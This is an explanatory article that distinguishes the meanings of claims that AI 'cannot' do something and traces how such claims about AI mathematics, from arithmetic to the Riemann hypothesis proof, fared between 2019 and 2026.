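# Claims that AI cannot do something: how "impossible" has changed its meaning, and how forecasters should judge such claims

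## What people mean when they say AI cannot do something

An impossibility claim is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI), or some kind of it, cannot do a particular thing, either ever or within a stated time. "AI cannot do original mathematics" is one example. People have made such claims about computing machines since the 1840s, when the most ambitious of those machines existed only as drawings. Anyone who makes or judges AI forecasts meets them constantly. Whether to believe one depends first on what "cannot" means, which can be anything from that the task is logically contradictory to that it would cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

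The term "AI" is also ambiguous. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, because it covers separate systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech or match photographs of faces. A claim about what "AI" cannot do may therefore be true of one system and false of another. In recent disputes the speaker usually means a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the values so that the piece that did come next gets a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a likely piece, appends it and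 repeats. Companies usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason through problems in steps.

Even when it is clear which AI is meant, "AI cannot do something" can mean at least eight things. Seven of these are about what machines do, and the eighth is about what a word means.

| Sense of "cannot" | What the sentence then asserts | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | A machine that did original mathematics would involve a contradiction | A proof, or a flaw in the proof |
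| Physically impossible | A law of nature forbids such a machine | A derivation from an established law |
| Infeasible | A program could do it, but only with more computing than anyone could ever supply | A proven minimum for the work required, or a faster algorithm |
| Out of reach of one method | LLMs (or hand-written rules) will never do it, though something else might | Arguments about the method, and results from systems that use it |
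| Beyond today's systems | No existing system does it | One demonstration refutes it |
| Not by a date | No system will do it before, say, 2030 | Trends and past cases now, the outcome later |
| Not reliably or affordably | Systems succeed too seldom, or at too high a price | Success rates over all attempts, with costs |
| Not "really" | Whatever the machine writes, it is not doing mathematics in the full sense | Sometimes nothing observable |

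### Limits from logic, physics and computing

Some tasks are logically impossible for computers. No program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem and derive it from a result Alan Turing published in 1936. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and looping if it is "stops". The prediction about the second program would always be wrong, so the first program cannot exist, however much speed or memory a computer has. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, treats this as the model of a true logical limit.

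The theorem rules out a program that is right about every case. Human mathematicians do original work without meeting that standard, so the theorem does not support the claim that AI cannot do original mathematics. Anyone who claims that this is logically impossible needs a different proof, one that starts from what originality requires and derives a contradiction.

The laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, though logic alone does not. In 2007 the AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel complained that people treated general machine intelligence as if it were such a machine, when by all known science it appeared quite possible. Rapaport contrasts their remark with a 2023 book that draws exactly this parallel. Mathematicians are physical objects too, so anyone who claims that physics prevents AI from doing mathematics needs to explain which law stops computers but not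 brains.

A more plausible meaning of "cannot" is that the task would take too much computation. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a program could in principle find every provable theorem by listing all possible strings of symbols and checking each one. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings that are 100 symbols long, and interesting proofs are much longer than that, so this method is infeasible even though the task is computable.

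The words "by this route" matter because claims of infeasibility usually assume that no shortcut exists. A well-known assumption of this kind in computer science is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula made of three-term clauses can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis holds that every method needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Hundreds of papers use it to set limits on what computers can do in reasonable time. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the company had checked the proof in Lean, but no independent expert had validated it. The article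 adds that the specialists who agreed to examine the proof, including two who formulated the hypothesis, wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification.

If the refutation stands, many results about infeasible tasks will lose their basis, but that won't make the tasks easy. In a statement carried by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, OpenAI cautioned that practical algorithms would take significant further research. Even a sound limit may matter less than it seems to, because it typically concerns the hardest cases. Rapaport points out that people solve some versions of problems that are intractable in general.

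### One method, today's systems, a date, a budget

Many claims that AI cannot do something apply only to one way of building it. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that LLMs lacked a real ability to remember, reason, revise beliefs or make plans. He added that nobody had shown these abilities to be uncomputable, and that symbolic programs, which work by explicit rules, already had some of them. His claim was about LLMs on their own, and he hoped to see the two combined. The scope of such claims can be unclear. For example, if an LLM writes a proof and a separate program checks it and sends back the errors, people may disagree about whether this counts as an LLM doing mathematics. The person making the claim should decide what counts before the result comes in.

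In the mildest sense, saying that AI cannot do something means only that current systems cannot do it. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians put research questions to two leading LLMs, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, in a project called First Proof. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, was impressed by how well the models strung known arguments together. But he had not yet seen a plausible example of "a truly new idea" from one, heise reported in *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?*, which left open whether later models might produce one. One of the project's organisers told Columbia News, in *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?*, that the answer to what the models can do "will certainly change, and probably will change quickly". By 21 May mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in model outputs, for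 instance in the solution of problem 1196 on the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions, according to Castelvecchi (2026) in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*.

Whether the Erdős solution refuted Hairer depends on what "original" means. He asked for a new idea or a fundamentally new concept, while the solution impressed people because it connected subfields in a surprising way. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set a higher standard when he told Live Science that mathematics was still waiting for a computer to prove a theorem "that no human can prove". A system could meet one of these standards and fail the others, so a single demonstration settles the matter only among people who have agreed on a standard.

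Researchers try to get round this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let them compare systems on equal terms. Bender describes the standard precaution of testing on "held-out" data that played no part in building the system, since repeating answers already in its data would prove little. When AI companies announced results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that what AI can do depends on the testing method. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, which reported his remark, also noted that contest problems take hours and research problems can take years. So a low score is good evidence about the systems tested, under the conditions of the test, but weak evidence about next year's systems and almost none about machines in general.

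Adding a date changes the claim again. According to Boston Review, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that computers would match humans in mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within a decade. A sceptic who replied "not within ten years" would have been right, but one who replied "never" would have been wrong about chess by 1997, when IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

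Claims with a date are well suited to probability forecasts. A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 100 per cent) for how likely a stated event is by a stated time. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events to which she gives 20 per cent will happen. Other percentages can easily be mistaken for forecasts. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The 70 per cent is part of the event he predicted, and he gave no figure for how confident he was that the event would happen.

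Only a claim of strict impossibility implies a probability of zero. If an expert says "AI cannot do this" and means "no system does it yet", a forecaster who puts the probability of AI doing it in the next ten years at zero has misread the expert.

Some people who say AI cannot do something mean that it cannot do it reliably or at an acceptable cost. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems. They had attempted about 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), which makes the success rate roughly 9 per cent. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that a computer can check. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* adds that some of the solutions are partial and that many still lacked independent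 verification. If even a modest share of them holds up, the claim that "no system can do original mathematics" is very hard to defend on any ordinary meaning of "original". One can still claim that AI cannot do it reliably, with the large qualification that humans had also failed to solve these problems. OpenAI has not released data on which problems its agents failed to solve, so nobody can say what kind of mathematics the 9 per cent represents.

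The same announcement points the other way on cost, since the average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. The most famous problems can cost far more. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its attempt on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven celebrated questions. Whether that is affordable depends on who is paying and what a solution is worth to them.

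### "But it does not really do it"

Physics World quoted a researcher who marvelled that generative AI was "doing mathematics so well without any understanding of mathematics". No machine-generated proof could refute this remark, since the researcher already accepts that the machine does mathematics well. Two people could agree on all of a machine's output, scores and errors and still disagree about whether it understands mathematics, because they define "understanding" differently.

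The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had put the thought more sharply in a 1949 lecture, which Turing quotes. Jefferson held that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes rather than merely signal it. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view makes it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, since the only way to be sure would be to be that person. He suspected that Jefferson did not want to go that far, and proposed testing the machine by questioning it about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student to find out whether the student has merely learned something by rote. The examiner could ask, for example, whether "a spring day" or "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day".

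Turing's test identifies the uses of "really" that have observable consequences. "It does not really understand the proof" may mean that the machine will fail if someone changes a condition in the theorem or asks which step would break. That is a claim about performance, which someone could test in an afternoon. If the machine passes and the speaker still says that it does not understand, the claim has become one about definition or consciousness. Such claims can matter a great deal, but they involve no observable outcome to forecast.

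Objections to the value of machine mathematics are easy to confuse with doubts that machines can do it. After OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter. According to Hindustan Times, they warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. They were worried about what happens to mathematics when machines solve its problems, so it would be a mistake to count them among the people who say machines cannot solve them.

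### Lovelace's note and Turing's list

Both of the best-known early sources show how a claim can change its meaning. In 1842 the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea published *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, which described a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage, an English mathematician, designed but never finished. Ada Lovelace published an English translation in 1843 with long notes of her own. In one of them she wrote that the engine had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

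Her sentence is about one machine, the Analytical Engine. In the same note she asks whether the engine could follow mathematical analysis in its whole extent, and replies that only building it and seeing its results could satisfy everyone. In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree took Lovelace to be describing the machines of her time, and left open whether later ones might think for themselves. Turing accepted this reading and added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the engine could in principle have done so too, although Lovelace had no evidence to encourage that belief.

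Later versions of the objection say that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing tried a more testable version, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and reported that machines often surprised him. He expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. Turing observed that this reply leads back to the argument about consciousness. The objection began as a remark about an unbuilt engine of the 1840s, grew into a claim about what any machine could ever do, and then became a claim that no machine's behaviour could disprove.

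Menabrea's claim about the engine is a smaller example of the same thing. He wrote that it must "necessarily" exclude all trial and guess-work because it was an automaton and not a thinking being. By 1950 Turing could describe computers with instructions that amounted to throwing a die, which showed that Menabrea had mistaken a feature of one design for a necessity.

Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He noted that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought they rested on induction, or generalising from cases. A person has seen thousands of machines that are ugly, serve one narrow purpose each and show little variety of behaviour, and concludes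 that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

The items on the list use "cannot" in different senses, which is part of why the argument over them made little progress. Lack of variety came from the limited storage of the hardware of the day. Until shortly before 1950, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare, but the Manchester computer of that year held about 165,000 binary digits. The claim that machines cannot enjoy strawberries mostly means that they cannot "really" enjoy them. "Machines cannot make mistakes" confuses malfunctioning with stating something false. An abstract machine cannot malfunction, because its mathematical definition leaves malfunctions out, but a machine that prints sentences can still print a false one.

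Turing's diagnosis explains why people believed these claims, but it does not show that any of them was false. Generalising from known machines can also be reasonable. In 1950, existing computers were probably the best guide to what computers would do in 1951. Such generalisations fail when the sample of machines is narrow and whatever limits those machines, as storage did then, is changing fast.

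### A strong claim on weak grounds

The most common error in this field is to assert a strong claim but defend only a weaker one. Rapaport documents a clear case in his review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the 2023 book with the perpetual motion comparison. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in the book that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with abilities as broad as a person's, is impossible because it would need a mathematical model of the brain, and the brain is too complex to model. Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of this claim. The "Epistemic Cannot" means that no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems are currently known, and the "Logical Cannot" means that there cannot be any. He objects that Landgrebe and Smith "assert the Logical Cannot, but they support it by the Epistemic Cannot."

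The book's wording supports him. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility for reasons internal to mathematics, as with the halting problem, but they give no proof of that kind. In their detailed arguments, they write that complex systems do not fit "any known type" of mathematical model, or that "any existing form of mathematics" falls short. They accept that mathematicians will find new types of model, but rely on the authority of leaders in the field, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to rule out the revolution that would be needed. Rapaport asks whether physicists before Newton and Leibniz invented the calculus might have said the same about understanding physics.

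Rapaport is an AI researcher and takes a side in this dispute, but his point does not depend on that. It also leaves room for a weaker version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim. If no known mathematics can model the brain, and if AGI needs such a model (Rapaport denies that it does), then AGI requires a discovery that nobody knows how to make. That would justify giving a low probability to AGI by an early date, but not claiming that AGI will never be built.

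Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat the absence of a proof against something as a reason to expect it soon. In the 2007 passage that Rapaport quotes, Pennachin and Goertzel called AGI "merely an engineering problem", though certainly a very difficult one. A reader could not have inferred from that phrase whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

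## How the meaning of "impossible" shifted in mathematics, 2019 to 2026

Claims about what AI cannot do have changed faster in mathematics than almost anywhere else, partly because mathematical answers are easy to check. In 2019 critics pointed out that a language model could not reliably add one to two. By December 2026 a language model had helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, and critics were asking whether anybody understood the proof. Many of the sceptics described existing systems accurately, but they or their readers wrongly assumed that later models would have the same limits.

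### From trophies on a table to Olympiad gold

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early LLM, in February 2019. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested it by typing the opening of a story and letting the model write the rest. In one example from his essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and the model gave the total as five. Marcus blamed such errors on the way GPT-2 was trained, not on a limit of computers in general. He argued that a system trained only to predict text keeps no record of what is happening in the world the text describes, so more text and bigger networks would not fix the errors.

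GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many adjustable values. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) reported that it got all the two-digit additions in the test right, about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones and fewer than 10 per cent of the five-digit ones. Size alone had fixed some of the errors, which counted against Marcus. But a child who has learned to carry digits can add five-digit numbers too, so GPT-3 had probably not learned the general method. The practical claim failed when later models did such sums easily. By then, though, their makers had added training in step-by-step reasoning, and often a tool for running code, so the narrower claim about text prediction alone was never cleanly tested.

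The debate then turned to proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours, and requires full written solutions. In July 2025 MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, graded publicly available models on that year's problems. The best earned about 13 of 42 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Within days OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35, the threshold for gold. Both companies said their models had worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and OpenAI added that its model had no internet access or other tools. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own, which is weaker evidence, but it also published the proofs so that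 others could check them.

MathArena's finding remained true of the models it had tested, but within a week a new result disproved it as a claim about AI in general. Most of the forecasters who in 2022 had thought such a result unlikely by 2025 were also wrong. People next doubted whether AI could do research, where nobody knows in advance whether a problem has an answer.

### FrontierMath and a corrected yardstick

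Epoch AI, a research organisation, had already built a benchmark meant to be closer to research mathematics. *FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) described hundreds of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. The paper also included the views of several Fields medallists. Terence Tao expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years, and Timothy Gowers thought that getting even one right was well beyond the systems of the day.

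Tao had dated his claim, though loosely. The first challenge to it came about six weeks later, when OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. This result was less decisive than it looked, because the medallists had seen some of the hardest problems and the set also included much easier ones. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. When Epoch ran its own test on the released version of o3, the model scored only about 10 per cent.

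In July 2025 Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, to FrontierMath. It had 50 problems, and the best score at launch was about 5 per cent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

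The corrections cannot explain the rise, though. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been so faulty that no correct answer could earn a mark, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would have been about 9 per cent on the sound problems, far below 97.6. Tao's "several years at least" turned out to be under two years. But the people who write benchmark questions must already know the answers, so even a perfect score leaves open whether a model can solve a problem that nobody has solved.

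### A claim that OpenAI withdrew

The first prominent claim that a model had solved open mathematical problems was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on Paul Erdős's list and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website cataloguing the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. He marks a problem "open" when he personally knows of no paper that solves it. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

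Sceptics were right that week, and anyone who had raised their estimate of AI's mathematical ability because of the post should have lowered it again. The episode also shows that a claim of success needs both a correct proof and evidence that the problem was open and the solution was not already in print.

Such evidence came within months, and not only from Erdős problem 1196. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this result the first time an LLM had settled a somewhat famous problem. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the company's top model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old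 question in algebraic geometry, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried as *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

### Navier–Stokes: which problem did OpenAI solve?

Doubts about AI then shifted to the hardest problems. According to the subtitle of Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, published around June 2026, new results challenged AI's promise on the equations of fluid flow and suggested "a more human path forward". On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

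The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. In standard notation they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller. A second equation says that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which they call a singularity or blow-up.

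The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one is eligible for the prize. Under A and B, the motion always stays smooth when there is no outside force. Under C and D, there is some smooth starting motion and some smooth force for which the motion does not stay smooth. In each pair, one statement covers unbounded space and the other covers a space that repeats itself. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

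Allowing an outside force, f, still leaves a hard problem, because f must be smooth. If one takes an arbitrary motion that blows up, puts it into the equation and calls whatever is left over f, then f will normally blow up too. The solution has to be a runaway motion in which the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity cancel so exactly that what remains is smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite.

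Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already worked out much of the approach. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, they stacked an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, so that the sum contained a singularity. The combined force was rough, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents in the group that succeeded, and they had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. OpenAI's staff guided the agents by giving different groups different versions of the problem, moving agents over from other problems once this one looked promising, and using another program to pass the best ideas from group to group.

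Reports disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes problem is now solved. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled "that the problem was solved". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says it "may finally have been resolved". In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still listed the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved before that month. *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, says the BBC reported in early December that researchers had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

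Part of this disagreement is about which version of the problem matters. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) notes that C or D is enough for the prize but does not settle every case. Many mathematicians care most about a fluid with no external force acting on it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper, written with AI assistance, claiming that such a fluid can blow up too. Hindustan Times reported that the proof depends on a numerical calculation and that they had not released its certificate by late November.

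The version of Navier–Stokes with a force has a published proof, which OpenAI checked in Lean. There is a good case that it meets the official wording, but no prize has been awarded, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim one. The version without a force has a serious but incomplete public claim. A forecaster whose question was "will AI solve Navier–Stokes in 2026?" would now need to know which version it referred to.

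Credit is also disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on related equations with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If their ideas reached the model this way, the proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can find such ideas unaided.

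On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them, while OpenAI's figure of 372 covers only long-standing problems. For the claim that AI cannot do original mathematics, the breadth of the results matters more than the exact count. A sceptic could attribute one solved problem to luck or to unusually thorough earlier work, but it is hard to explain hundreds that way.

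### The Riemann hypothesis, August to November 2026

For numbers s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate. If Riemann was right, this difference never grows much faster than the square root of x, and the primes are distributed about as regularly as they could be.

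In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros in question lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told Scientific American that even on a very optimistic view there was "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis". He reasoned, correctly, that because there are infinitely many zeros, even a proof for 100 per cent of them would leave room for exceptions. In the same sense, 100 per cent of whole numbers are not perfect squares, although there are infinitely many perfect squares.

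In October OpenAI's release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros all lie at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Jonathan Keating, also of Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see that proved in his lifetime. Even then, few people thought a proof of the full hypothesis was close. Tao speculated that month that people and AI might prove it together by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.

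On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved it. He published about 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper.

Maynard's August remark was about particular methods, and it may still be true, since Alpöge used different ones. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed and supplied other crucial steps. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and warned that his summary of them might make no sense.

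On this account, which comes only from Alpöge, the proof was joint work and the choice of approach was human. He has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so outsiders cannot tell how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner.

### What the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified

A proof that passes Lean can still mislead. The theorem written in the code may not match the famous problem, the proof may rely on a hidden assumption that needed proof, or Lean itself may contain a bug.

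On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean programming language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of formal mathematics, issued a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They ran several independent checkers, including Lean's own and others written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The organisations checked an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

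They could rely on older work for the wording of the theorem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times wrote several days later that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the formal statement matched the real problem, but the joint statement covers that check.

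The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same assertion about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and on which many other theorems depend. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese repost, reports that an independent verifier named Sutherland checked five statements, including some on the generalised version, and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. This is encouraging, but it is one person's check reported second-hand, so the generalised claim has weaker public support than the classical one.

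The certificate also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Datta (2026) reported in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that by 29 November one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and called it correct. That is less than half a per cent of the original length, but still far from an explanation a mathematician could read in a week. Many reports mention a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the figure is best left out of arguments about the proof's complexity.

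In the first days, Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He later said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the news "an announcement of historic significance", but said the prize rules date from before AI. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The lack of a prize in December 2026 is therefore not evidence against the proof. A forecast question that resolves on the award could stay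 open until 2028 or later, even if every mathematician already accepts the result.

### New questions and replaced claims

Each of these results drew objections, some of which deserve an answer whatever one thinks of the original claim. One is about whether anyone understands the Riemann proof. For most of history, mathematicians could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so they had to understand it to be convinced. Lean lets them verify a proof they don't understand. Tao explained in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is not yet known whether this proof contains either, but people can find out by studying it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand. His complaint is about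 how mathematicians should behave, and the proof could still be right.

The cost of such work is only partly known so far. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost for Navier–Stokes at several million dollars, and OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The figures probably differ because the first is OpenAI's own cost and the second is its selling price. Either amount would pay a mathematician's salary for many years, though mathematicians had not solved the problem before.

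Forecasters can also fairly ask how much the human did. A 2025 prediction that AI would not prove a great theorem without expert guidance is consistent with the Riemann proof, because Alpöge guided the AI. The work of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents is harder to reconcile with that prediction, although they also had guidance and built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Other objections only replace a claim that has failed with a new one. One is that OpenAI did not solve the real Navier–Stokes problem because it used an outside force. The unforced problem is older and arguably deeper, and people can fairly say that it remains open. But statements C and D of the Clay Institute's problem have allowed an outside force since 2000, so someone who predicted that AI would not solve the Millennium problem cannot exclude them after the fact. Another objection is that the agents relied on earlier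 human ideas, but nearly every mathematician does too, and by that standard most human theorems would not be original either.

Kevin Buzzard's standard, a theorem that no human can prove, has a different weakness. It is nearly impossible to meet, because nobody can show that humans will never prove something just because they have not done so yet. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo himself said that it was not fit for submission. If the proof holds up, a human could prove the Riemann hypothesis after all. Buzzard set his standard before these results, so he did not retreat to it in response to them.

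An objection such as "nobody understands it" raises a fair question when the speaker wants to know what the proof is worth. It replaces the original claim when the speaker had predicted that AI would never find such a proof and now cites the lack of understanding as the reason the prediction was right.

| Claim | Sense of "cannot" | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictors cannot keep count in a simple story (Marcus) | Out of reach of one method | 2020 | Later models do such sums easily; no clean test of text prediction alone |
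| Public models cannot earn an Olympiad bronze (MathArena) | Beyond today's systems | July 2025 | True of the models tested; unreleased models reached gold within days |
| FrontierMath's hard problems will resist AI for several years (Tao) | Not by a date | November 2024 | Wrong: GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a harder, corrected tier in under two years |
| GPT-5 has solved ten open Erdős problems (Weil; a claim of success) | None: it asserts that AI can | October 2025 | Withdrawn: the solutions were already in the literature |
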